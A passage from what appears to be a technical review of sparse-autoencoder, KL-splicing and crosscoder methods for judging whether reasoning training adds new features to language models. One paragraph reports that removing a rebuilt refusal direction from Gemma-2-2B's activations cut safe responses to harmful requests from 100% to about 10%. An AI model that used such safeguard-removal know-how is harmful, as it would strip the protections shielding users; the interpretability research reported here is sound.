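The extra SAE also helps when reweighting alone causes a fail. Suppose the base model has a feature that fires once in ten million tokens of web text. Giving that feature a latent would barely reduce the training loss of an SAE trained on web text. If reasoning training makes the feature fire once every 200 tokens, the web-trained SAE will reconstruct those tokens badly, even though only the feature's frequency has changed, not its direction. If the base model also activates the feature when it reads reasoning traces,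 an SAE trained on those traces could learn it.

Training can change the norm of activation vectors. The SAE's biases fit the scale of the base model's activations, so a longer vector can push weak latents above zero and a shorter one can turn off useful latents. The control is to rescale the reasoning model's activations to the base model's average norm before encoding, and to compare FVU with and without rescaling. Galichin and colleagues normalised each model's activations this way when comparing pairs on the same tokens.

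The exploratory project *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?* found that the special tokens at the start of the prompt produced by far the largest latent activations in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A base model may have little or no training on such tokens, so researchers should report FVU for the generated reasoning alone and list the tokens they exclude.

**Wrong layer or hook point.** The hook point is the place in the network where a researcher reads the activation, such as before or after a particular layer. Software packages number these places differently, and an SAE trained on the output of layer 15 will still run on the output of layer 16. The mistake may be hard to notice because adjacent layers have similar representations. *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghilardi, Belotti et al., 2024) uses this similarity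 to train SAEs for one layer starting from a neighbour's. Being off by one layer could therefore look like mild drift caused by reasoning training. The control is to reproduce the SAE's published error on the base model first, then check that the error is lower at the intended hook point than at the neighbouring ones.

Training might change the coordinates of the activation space, slightly rotating or shifting the whole space while later layers adjust to match. Every feature would keep its role, but its direction would move, and the frozen SAE would fail. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) to transfer SAE weights between models of different sizes. As a control, a researcher could use the same technique to fit an affine map from reasoning-model to base-model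 activations on ordinary text, apply it to the reasoning activations before encoding, and reverse it after decoding. If FVU then falls to the base model's level, most of the failure came from the change of coordinates.

If reconstruction still fails after all of these checks, that is fairly good evidence that the reasoning model uses directions outside the base dictionary. It doesn't show that the base model lacked those directions, because no finite SAE captures everything its model represents.

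### Why a pass is weak

The main trouble with a pass is that rare features contribute almost nothing to average variance. Suppose a new feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens. On those tokens it carries a share $s$ of the variance, and the base SAE misses it completely. Let $V$ be the average squared distance from the mean over all tokens and $V_f$ the average over tokens where the feature fires. The missing feature adds $sV_f$ to the squared error on those tokens, and so $psV_f$ to the average error. The increase in FVU is

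$$\Delta\text{FVU} = \frac{p\,s\,V_f}{V} \approx p\,s$$

where the approximation holds if the tokens have typical variance. With $p = 0.001$ and $s = 0.1$ the cost is 0.0001. Variance explained would fall from, say, 85% to 84.99%.

A feature that fires once in a thousand tokens could still be central to reasoning. In a 5,000-token chain of thought it would fire five times, which is enough to make the model drop five failed approaches. The small rise in FVU that Du and colleagues measured, 0.018, could come from missing 180 such features entirely, if the features' directions were orthogonal.

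Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SharedSAE* that their evaluation has the same weakness, because averages over all tokens give little weight to rare ones. The remedy is to measure FVU on the tokens where a new mechanism would have to act, such as the last few before the model writes "Wait". On the tokens where the feature fires, missing it raises FVU by $s$, or 0.1 in the example. That is a thousand times the increase in the all-token average, so it is easier to detect. Running the base model on the same tokens provides a control. This targeted measurement helps only if the researcher already suspects where the mechanism acts.

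Variance can also concentrate in a direction that has little to do with content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that in the middle layers of ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction, the first principal component. A few extremely large values, known as massive activations, cause this. If $w_1$ is that direction's share of the variance, then

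$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

where $\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ is the error along the first principal component and $\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$ the error in all other directions. An SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the total looks excellent whatever happens elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. These were small SAEs trained on 5 million tokens, and larger ones would presumably miss less, but the arithmetic that hides the error would be the same.

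If $w_1 = 0.999$ and the rare feature carries a tenth of the content variance on its tokens, missing it adds only 0.0000001 to the FVU instead of 0.0001. Leaving out the first token of each text solves the problem for Llama-3.1-8B, reducing the dominant direction's share of variance from 97% to 3%, but not for Qwen2.5-7B, where the share stays at 99.7%. Since so much research on reasoning training uses Qwen models, a passing result on one should be reported with an FVU calculated after removing the first principal component.

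A large dictionary can also approximate a direction that it doesn't contain. Suppose ten old directions are at right angles to each other and each has a cosine of 0.3 with the new direction $e_3$. Each can account for 0.3², or 9%, of the squared length of $e_3$, so together they can account for 90%. The SAE would then reconstruct the new feature quite well, but as ten old features that happen to fire together. The encoder may not find this combination, but a dictionary with 65,536 latents has many others.

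Imitating a new feature makes the reconstruction less sparse, since that one feature takes up ten latents. If the number of active latents can vary, a researcher can count them in both models on the same traces. The Mistral base SAE had more active latents when run on the chat model, which could be a sign of imitation, though a change of norm could also cause it. A Top-k SAE fixes the count by design. Du and colleagues cite their constant count of 32 throughout RL, along with the nearly stable FVU, as a sign that the dictionary had not degraded, but the count could not have changed. For a Top-k SAE, one can instead increase $k$ until it reconstructs the reasoning model's activations as well as it reconstructs the base model's at the original $k$. Needing 130 latents where the base model needed 100 would suggest that the dictionary is approximating something it lacks.

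A pass also means less if part of the dictionary was retrained. Ognev and colleagues attached Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to a frozen set of latents learned from base models, including its own base model, and reached 1.006 times the explained variance of a dedicated SAE. But they trained a new encoder and decoder for the chat model, and the decoder contains the directions. The result suggests that the old latents' activity patterns fit the chat model well, but it doesn't show whether the directions were already present in the base models.

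### Looking inside the error

The most useful evidence may be in the residual $r = x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If training added nothing, the two models' residuals on the same traces should look alike. A researcher can find the directions along which the reasoning model's residual varies most and check how much the base model's residual varies along each. Suppose one direction accounts for 10% of the residual variance in the reasoning model but 0.1% in the base model, and the reasoning model's residual is largest along it just before the model abandons an approach. That direction is a candidate for a new feature. But if the base model's raw activations also vary along it on some other text, the feature already existed and the SAE missed it.

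Comparing with the base model is essential because the residual is never pure noise. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which much of an SAE's error was linearly predictable from the activation itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) offers a simple model of why reasoning in particular might end up in the residual. It treats a reasoning activation as one stable direction plus random variation spread evenly over many others. If the stable part has strength 1 and the variation has the same total size, spread over 100 directions, the typical strength along each of those directions is only 0.1. An SAE that ignores anything below 0.5 would keep the stable direction and drop nearly all of the variation, which is half of the squared length. If reasoning training spread a change over many weak directions, the change would disappear into this error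 on both models, and a search for a single strong direction in the residual would also miss it.

The size of a reconstruction error is also a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild the direction that controls refusal in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B from the 64 base-SAE latents that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model. The rebuilt direction had a cosine of only 0.51 with the real one, so about three-quarters of the squared length was missing. Removing it from the model's activations still cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the real direction did. Conversely, a tiny error could contain the part of the activation that later layers depend on, so researchers also put the reconstruction back into the network and measure the change in its output with KL divergence.

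## KL divergence and thresholds for calling a mechanism unexplained

To test whether a base dictionary's reconstruction errors affect behaviour, researchers put the reconstruction back into the reasoning model and measure how far its predictions move, using KL divergence in nats. They then have to decide how large the divergence must be before the base model's features count as an insufficient explanation.

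### Splicing in a reconstruction

The reasoning model first writes a trace. A researcher then runs the model over this fixed trace twice, once normally and once with the activation $x$ at the hook point replaced by the base dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ at every token. The remaining layers run as usual. Each position has two next-token distributions for the same preceding text, $P$ from the intact model and $Q$ from the spliced one.

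Unlike variance explained, KL divergence measures how much the dictionary's errors change the model's output. If training added a direction $e_3$ that no later layer reads, the base dictionary would leave part of the variance unexplained, but $P$ and $Q$ would be identical. The two measures can also rank real dictionaries differently. Ognev and colleagues trained a separate reference SAE for each of four base models. The one for Gemma-3 explained more variance than the one for Qwen3 (86.8% against 83.8%), yet splicing it in changed the output more (0.25 nats against 0.19).

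Both figures are forward divergences, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$, where $P$ is the intact model's distribution and $Q$ is the spliced model's. The forward divergence is large when the splice suppresses tokens that the intact model would write, while the reverse, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)$, is large when the splice promotes tokens that the intact model would almost never write. Suppose the intact model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.05 and the splice cuts this to 0.0001, with the remaining probability on one other token in both cases. The forward divergence is then 0.26 nats and the reverse is only 0.05. The forward direction is therefore the better choice for testing whether base features can sustain a behaviour.

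Neither direction of KL divergence shows whether a splice produces too much of a behaviour or too little. If the intact model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.3, a splice that lowers it to 0.1 and one that raises it to 0.57 both have a forward divergence of about 0.15 nats. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Magnitude* that the direction of RL's changes matters more than their size, and they measure that direction with the signed difference in a token's log-probability. Reporting this difference alongside KL for a few tokens of interest takes almost no extra work.

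Top-1 agreement is a cruder measure. It is the share of positions at which $P$ and $Q$ have the same most probable token, or greedy token. Many papers also report cross-entropy (CE), the average negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. If the intact model sampled the text from its own unmodified probabilities, the two measures are linked by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log Q(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log P(x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$$

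so the expected rise in cross-entropy after splicing is exactly the forward divergence. On web text, which neither model wrote, the link breaks. A splice can then change the predictions a good deal while raising cross-entropy very little.

### Why the floor matters

Researchers often convert cross-entropy into a recovered fraction:

$$\text{CE recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{floor}}-\text{CE}_{\text{splice}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{floor}}-\text{CE}_{\text{intact}}}$$

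The floor can be zero-ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros, or mean-ablation, which replaces it with the average activation. Both nearly destroy the model's performance, so almost any reconstruction looks excellent by comparison. In the invented example below, the intact reasoning model has a cross-entropy of 0.60 on its own traces. One splice raises this to 0.80, and a worse one raises it to 1.00.

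| Floor | CE of the floor | Recovered, splice at 0.80 | Recovered, splice at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 12.00 | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Mean activation | 7.00 | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| Unmodified base model | 0.95 | 42.9% | −14.3% |

The worse splice predicts the reasoning trace less well than the base model does, so it has preserved nothing that reasoning training added. It still scores 96.5% when the floor is set by replacing activations with zeros. Ognev and colleagues used the mean activation as their floor, and their reference SAEs recovered 96.3% of the cross-entropy on average while moving the output by 0.27 nats. That floor suited their purpose of comparing dictionaries. The base model is the informative floor for a question about reasoning training, because the question is what explains the gap between the base model and the reasoning model.

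Top-1 agreement has the same weakness, since nobody subtracts a floor from it. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) took 50 greedy answers from each of several RL-trained models and checked how often the base model's greedy token matched the next token in the answer. For Qwen2.5-32B, it matched at 95.2% of positions, yet RL had raised the model's accuracy from 68.6% to 81.3% on MATH500 and from 3.3% to 27.6% on AIME 2024. If 95% agreement were enough to call a reconstruction faithful, the base model would pass without any RL training.

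With KL divergence and the base model's distribution $B$ as the floor, the recovered fraction is

$$R = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|B)}$$

because the intact model's divergence from itself is zero. This version still credits the dictionary with changes that happened elsewhere. In case C, the rewiring case, the activation at the hook point is the same in both models and only a later layer has changed. The splice leaves that later layer in place, so $R$ is 100% even though the training gain has nothing to do with the reconstructed activation. To catch this, a researcher can compute a second floor by splicing the base model's own activation into the reasoning model. In case C this second floor is already zero, which shows that there was nothing at the hook point to explain.

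### How much of a gap is dictionary error

Part of any KL gap comes from the way researchers train dictionaries. The usual loss penalises every error in the activation according to its size, whether or not later layers respond to it. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a KL term for only the last 25 million training tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

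The factor $\alpha$ is recalculated for every batch to give both terms equal weight. Across SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, this short fine-tune removed 20% to 50% of the rise in cross-entropy from splicing. Karvonen also tried small adapters in the language model and a linear correction after the SAE. Each helped by itself, but combining them added little. A very small correction to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the full benefit. Karvonen infers that ordinary SAEs share one easily corrected source of error.

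If a base dictionary spliced into a reasoning model gives a gap of 0.20 nats, perhaps 0.04 to 0.10 nats of it (20% to 50%) would vanish after such a fine-tune. These percentages come from SAEs spliced into the models they were trained on, so the range could differ for a transferred SAE. The fine-tuning must use the base model. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a version that changes only the decoder, which contains the dictionary's directions, so fine-tuning it against the reasoning model could add the direction whose absence the test is supposed to detect.

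A low KL divergence doesn't show that the dictionary found the model's real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with random baselines that have a frozen encoder or decoder. The baselines did only modestly worse on cross-entropy and KL. Those whose decoder vectors could move slightly from their starting values matched fully trained SAEs and sometimes beat them. Passing the KL threshold is therefore stronger evidence if such a baseline, with the same number of latents, fails on the same traces.

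Optimising for KL can make a dictionary less complete. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025, *Predictive Concept Decoders*) trained SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to reconstruct activations or to preserve the model's output. They checked whether any single latent could identify a user attribute such as marital status. With more training data, the KL-trained SAEs got worse at this. They suggest that KL may be too easy an objective, since a dictionary can preserve the next few predictions without representing much else. For this reason, it is best to report both KL and variance explained.

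### What a mean over tokens leaves out

Suppose the spliced model diverges from the intact one by 0.01 nats at 96% of positions and by 1.5 nats at the other 4%. The mean is

$$0.96 \times 0.01 + 0.04 \times 1.5 = 0.0096 + 0.06 \approx 0.07$$

and 86% of it comes from the 4%. A divergence of about 1.5 nats is drastic. It is what happens when a token falls from a probability of 0.85 to 0.10. A different splice could have a divergence of 0.07 at every position and never change the greedy token where the model is reasonably confident. The two have the same mean, but only one of them is likely to have lost the decision to abandon a failed approach.

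Small means also add up over a long trace. By the chain rule for KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x_{1:T})\,\|\,Q(x_{1:T})\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. At 0.02 nats per token, a trace of 6,000 tokens has a total divergence of 120 nats. The intact model typically gives its own trace a probability $e^{120}$, or about $10^{52}$, times as high as the spliced model does.

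Even a large total has the same defect as the mean, because it doesn't show how the divergence is distributed across tokens. It could come from a mild change of style at every token, such as choosing between two synonyms with odds of 60 to 40 instead of 50 to 50, or from 80 decisions at 1.5 nats each, with no difference anywhere else.

A small mean divergence also doesn't guarantee similar accuracy. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in any success rate between two models to $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the total divergence. At 120 nats the limit is 7.7, which is useless because success rates can't differ by more than 1. To guarantee accuracy within 5 percentage points, the total would have to be at most 0.005 nats, less than a millionth of a nat per token. No existing dictionary has a divergence close to that low. Researchers therefore need to let the spliced model write its own answers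 and score them. This also exposes errors that compound as the model writes. Measurements on a fixed trace miss them because every prefix comes from the intact model.

### Where base and RL-trained models differ

The 96-to-4 split in the example is fairly close to what researchers find when they compare base and RL-trained models directly. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions on the RL models' own answers to AIME problems, using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. JS divergence averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. It is symmetric, never exceeds 0.69 nats, and stays finite when the sampler has cut off a token in only one of the models.

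The JS divergence from the base model was near zero at over 98% of positions for SimpleRL, a model trained with GRPO, and at over 83% for DAPO, a GRPO variant that drops the KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability. A version trained with SFT differed from the base model at many more positions.

Meng and colleagues then tested on AIME 2024 whether these few positions matter. One model generated the answer, but the other supplied the next token wherever the JS divergence exceeded a threshold.

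| RL method | Model writing most of the text | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL | RL-trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| DAPO | RL-trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

Swapping the RL-trained model's tokens into the base model's output was enough to reproduce the RL-trained model's accuracy, and swaps in the other direction were enough to destroy it. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps. Where the models diverged strongly, the RL-trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model.

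Meng and colleagues describe RL as a sparse, targeted refinement. This is accurate for the output, but the change inside the network need not be sparse. Suppose training raised the logit of some token by 1 at every position. Where the base model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the trained model would diverge from it by 0.11 nats. Where the base model gave it 0.99, the divergence would be only 0.003. The change would look sparse despite being present everywhere, because it would only be visible where the base model was undecided. This can't fully explain the results for DAPO, which also overrode some confident predictions, but it does mean that counting divergent tokens doesn't measure how many places a mechanism is active.

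### What borrowed tokens show

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed version of the token-substitution experiment, with intervals and controls for each step. It needs no divergence threshold because it substitutes the RL-trained model's token wherever the greedy tokens of Qwen3-4B-Base and its GRPO-trained version differ. They collected 16 answers to each of 120 AIME problems and calculated the intervals by resampling the problems.

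| Condition | Accuracy | Share of RL gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own greedy token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| RL-trained model's greedy token at disagreements (about 4% of positions) | 18.44% | 90.5% (95% interval 77.0% to 108.6%) |
| RL-trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

Every answer with borrowed tokens also began with "Alright", so the second row is the fair comparison for the tokens after the opening. The later borrowed tokens added 5.21 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.12 to 7.55. Using the base model's own greedy token at disagreements added only 1.5 points. Most of the later gain therefore depended on the RL-trained model's choice of token, not just on stopping the base model from sampling at those points.

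The result held up fairly well elsewhere. Recovery was between 85% and 100% in each of the four competition years. On the easier MATH-500 problems, it was 106.6% for the same pair, 88.6% for Qwen3-8B and 86.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. Making the base model favour its own more likely answers, without using the RL-trained model, recovered 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500 and did not consistently improve results on AIME.

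The replacements don't support the conclusion that RL only taught the model when to write a few reflective words. In 38 successful answers to problems on which the base model had failed all 16 times, Zhang and colleagues counted 9,099 replacements that changed the text. About three-quarters were ordinary content words, while openings, pauses such as "Wait" and the prefix "Re-" made up only 2.6%. The few borrowed tokens also greatly affected the rest of the answer. The average length rose from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the RL-trained model's 6,504, although the base model still wrote 96% of the tokens.

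The RL-trained model ran at every step to supply these tokens, so its choice at token 4,000 could depend on a computation over all the preceding text. If RL had built a new error detector that ran continuously, the detector would still change the greedy token only occasionally, and borrowing those tokens would recover most of the gain. Both sides of the dispute would therefore predict high recovery, and the experiment shows where the gain arises in the output but not where it arises in the network.

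In a secondary test, they marked the 10% of positions where the two models' distributions had the highest KL divergence and tried to find them using only the base model's confidence, such as the probability of its first choice. A classifier ranked a marked position above an unmarked one 97% to 98% of the time. The base model's confidence therefore helps predict where RL will change its predictions, which fits the view that training attached new behaviour to an existing cue. The logit example weakens this inference, because even a uniform change would produce its highest divergences where the base model was uncertain, and so would account for some of the classifier's success. Knowing where to intervene was also not enough to raise accuracy, since forcing reflective tokens by rules based on these positions lowered it.

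### Building a threshold

None of these papers sets a fidelity value at which a mechanism counts as unexplained by base features, and there doesn't seem to be an agreed convention. The cut-offs they do use classify tokens rather than mechanisms. Meng and colleagues call a position highly divergent if its JS divergence exceeds 0.1, and Zhang and colleagues mark the top 10% of tokens by KL.

A workable criterion can be assembled from the controls already described:

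1. Collect reasoning traces that no dictionary has trained on. Call a token "high-disagreement" if the base and reasoning models' greedy choices differ there, and fix this division before using any dictionary.
2. Measure the floor, $K_{\text{floor}}$, which is the base model's KL divergence from the reasoning model.
3. Train one dictionary on the base model and one on the reasoning model, with the same traces, size, sparsity and KL fine-tuning. Splice each into the reasoning model to get $K_{\text{base}}$ and $K_{\text{ceiling}}$.
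4. Repeat the training from five random seeds for each model. Take as the margin the largest difference in KL between two dictionaries that differ only in their seed.
5. Report everything separately for high-disagreement tokens, ordinary tokens and all tokens.

The recovered fraction is then

$$R = \frac{K_{\text{floor}}-K_{\text{base}}}{K_{\text{floor}}-K_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

with a 95% interval from resampling whole problems, because tokens within one trace are not independent. The verdict is "unexplained" if, on high-disagreement tokens, $K_{\text{base}}$ exceeds $K_{\text{ceiling}}$ by more than the margin and the whole interval for $R$ lies below 80%. It is "explained" if the whole interval lies above 80%. Anything else is undecided.

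The following KL values are invented, but they show why the tokens need separate reporting.

| Compared with the intact reasoning model | Ordinary tokens (96%) | High-disagreement tokens (4%) | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (floor) | 0.01 | 1.50 | 0.0696 |
| Base-trained dictionary spliced in | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0720 |
| Reasoning-trained dictionary spliced in (ceiling) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0560 |
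| Recovered fraction | Not defined | 69% | −18% |

Over all tokens, the base dictionary appears worse than the base model because any dictionary adds a little noise on ordinary tokens, where the base and reasoning models barely differ. On high-disagreement tokens, the base dictionary closes 69% of the gap that a dictionary of its size could close. If the margin is 0.08 and the interval runs from 64% to 74%, random seeds can't account for the excess of 0.40 nats, and the verdict is "unexplained".

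The test needs a dictionary accurate enough to resolve the difference, which may be hard to get. Ognev and colleagues measured an average of 0.27 nats for SAEs in their own models on web text, almost four times the all-token floor in this example. If the reasoning-trained dictionary is no closer to the intact model than the base model is, $R$ is meaningless and the result is undecided, however large $K_{\text{base}}$ is.

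Cancelling the error that the dictionary makes on both models should help. Let $x_R$ and $x_B$ be the two models' activations on the same token. Instead of splicing in $\hat{x}_R$, the researcher splices in

$$\hat{x}_R + (x_B - \hat{x}_B)$$

The term in brackets is the part of the base model's activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Because it comes from the base model, adding it back can't introduce anything new from training. If the two models are identical, the sum is exactly $x_R$ and the divergence is zero. Any remaining divergence reflects only the difference between the two reconstruction errors. The floor in this version should be the divergence after splicing in $x_B$ alone.

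A result of "unexplained" applies only to this dictionary at this layer. As with variance explained, the missing item might be a base feature that the dictionary never learned. Even if the mechanism counts as explained, training may have built a new detector that acts on old features, as in case D, where the divergence would be zero.

### Is any cut-off arbitrary?

The 80% cut-off is arbitrary, and there is probably no natural cut-off that would be better. Meng and colleagues found no sharp jump as they swapped in more tokens, so there is no obvious point at which a partial explanation becomes adequate. In the example, a cut-off of 65% would change the verdict to "undecided", and one of 60% would change it to "explained".

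Still, the cut-off affects the verdict less than it might seem, because the floor, the ceiling and the margin are all measured. In the example, every cut-off from 75% to 100% gives the same verdict, and a researcher can report that range so readers can apply their own standard. Fixing the cut-off in advance is still worthwhile, so that nobody can choose it to suit the result.

The arbitrary choice of tokens is more worrying, but its effect can be checked. If the example used the 10% of tokens with the highest KL instead of the 4% where the greedy choices differ, the extra 6% would be ordinary tokens, and $R$ would fall only from 69% to 68%.

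The choice of benchmark can matter far more. Ouyang and colleagues take the difference in logits between a small RL-trained model and its base, and add it to a larger base model. With a 14B pair and a 32B base model, this recovered 95.3% of RL's accuracy gain on MATH500 but only 61.7% on AIME 2024. An 80% threshold would therefore give opposite verdicts on the two benchmarks, so a verdict should always name the problems it applies to. The threshold would be easiest to defend if researchers chose it by running the test on models with a deliberately implanted change and counting how often each candidate threshold gave the wrong answer.

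## Crosscoder decoder norms as evidence of new features

A frozen base dictionary can fail to reconstruct some of the reasoning model's activations, but the failure doesn't identify what is missing. A crosscoder is trained on both models at once, so it can learn a separate latent for a feature that only one model has. If a latent helps reconstruct the reasoning model's activations but contributes hardly at all to the base model's, researchers often conclude that training added a feature.

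Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Most later work compares base models with chat models, so "trained model" here means any fine-tuned version of a base model.

### One set of latents, two decoders

Both models read the same text, and at each token the researcher records the base model's activation $h^B$ and the trained model's activation $h^T$ at the same layer. A joint encoder turns the pair into one set of latent activations:

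$$z_j = \max\left(0,\; e_j^B\cdot h^B + e_j^T\cdot h^T + b_j\right)$$

Here $e_j^B$ and $e_j^T$ are the encoder vectors of latent $j$ and $b_j$ is a bias. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared latents:

$$\hat h^B = \sum_j z_j d_j^B + b^B, \qquad \hat h^T = \sum_j z_j d_j^T + b^T$$

The original loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a sparsity penalty:

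$$\mathcal{L} = \|h^B-\hat h^B\|^2 + \|h^T-\hat h^T\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j\left(\|d_j^B\| + \|d_j^T\|\right)$$

The penalty adds the two decoder norms. An alternative is to join the two vectors end to end and use the length of the result, $\sqrt{\|d_j^B\|^2+\|d_j^T\|^2}$. If the trained model's norm is 1 and the base model's is 0.1, reducing the smaller norm by 0.01 lowers the sum by 0.01 but the joined length by only about 0.001. Penalizing the sum therefore keeps pushing a small norm towards zero, which makes latents that belong to one model easier to identify. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the joined version does not produce such latents.

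### Two versions of the norm score

The relative decoder norm of Lindsey and colleagues, in the form that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use, is

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^T\| - \|d_j^B\|}{\max(\|d_j^T\|, \|d_j^B\|)}\right)$$

The relative difference in decoder norms runs from 0 (the latent contributes only to the base model) to 1 (only to the trained model). Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only up to 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9, and they leave scores between these bands unlabeled.

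A second version divides one norm by the sum:

$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^T\|}{\|d_j^T\| + \|d_j^B\|}$$

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses this one. For a latent with norm 2 in the trained model and 1 in the base model, $\Delta$ is ½(1 + ½) = 0.75 and $R$ is 2/3, or about 0.67.

Cut-offs on the two scales are easy to confuse. For a latent whose trained norm is larger than its base norm, let $r$ be the base norm divided by the trained norm. Then $\Delta = 1 - r/2$ and $R = 1/(1+r)$. A cut-off of 0.9 on $\Delta$, equivalent to 0.83 on $R$, accepts any latent whose base norm is at most 20% of its trained norm. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.95 on $R$, equivalent to 0.974 on $\Delta$, which lowers that limit to about 5%.

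In the toy model, pure gain (case A) doubles a feature's strength, which gives a score of 0.75, as in the worked example, and falls in neither band. Rewiring at a later layer (case C) leaves the score at 0.5. A new direction (case E) should score 1. The conjunction in case D could also score 1, because when both old features are active the trained model writes an extra $e_1 + e_2$ that the base model doesn't, and a crosscoder could give that extra amount a latent with a base norm of zero. This would be useful, since a base-trained dictionary passes case D, but it also means that a score of 1 doesn't necessarily indicate a new direction.

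Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' decoder-norm scores formed three clear clusters, with four to five thousand latents specific to each model. Most of these were not immediately interpretable. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found that in similar, smaller models, model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated text.

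They trace this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, while an exclusive one reduces it in only one, so it has to fire often to be worth including. This bias is awkward for research on reasoning, because the crosscoder is likely to omit a new feature that fires once in a thousand tokens. To counter it, they set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents, forced each to use the same decoder vector for both models, and cut the sparsity penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These latents captured much of the variation common to both models. The exclusive latents then fired less often, and most had a recognisable meaning.

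### How an old feature gets a score of 1

A latent that contributes only to the trained model must have a base norm near zero. The reverse does not always hold, because Minder and colleagues found two ways the loss can give a score of 1 to a feature that both models have.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose that on the same tokens the trained model writes a direction at strength 1 and the base model writes it at strength 0.3. Let $v$ and $u$ be the latent's contributions to the two reconstructions, each being its activation times a decoder norm. On those tokens the loss is

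$$(0.3-u)^2 + (1-v)^2 + \lambda(u+v)$$

and its minimum is at $u = \max(0,\, 0.3-\lambda/2)$ and $v = 1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, $u$ is 0 and $v$ is 0.7, so the latent scores 1. The true strengths would have given 0.85, outside the chat-only band.

The other artefact, latent decoupling, arises because one shared latent can incur the same penalty as two exclusive ones. A shared latent with activation 1 and two decoder vectors of norm 1 incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. The crosscoder could instead use two latents that fire together, one contributing only to the base model and one only to the trained model. Each incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, so the total penalty and the reconstruction are unchanged. But one latent now has a score of 1 and the other a score of 0, even though the models don't differ.

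Partial overlap increases the advantage of decoupling. If the two models write the same direction on partly overlapping sets of tokens, separating shared from model-specific use takes three latents, one for the shared tokens and one for each model's remaining tokens. Two decoupled latents, one per model, achieve the same loss and free a latent for another feature.

### Latent scaling

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues measure how well a latent's trained-model direction fits the base model's activations. They call this latent scaling. For a latent with activation $z_i$ on token $i$ and trained-model decoder $d$, they look for the multiplier $\beta$ that brings the latent closest to some target vectors $y_i$:

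$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \|\beta z_i d - y_i\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_i z_i\, d\cdot(\beta z_i d - y_i) = 0$, and therefore

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i z_i\,(d\cdot y_i)}{\|d\|^2\sum_i z_i^2}$$

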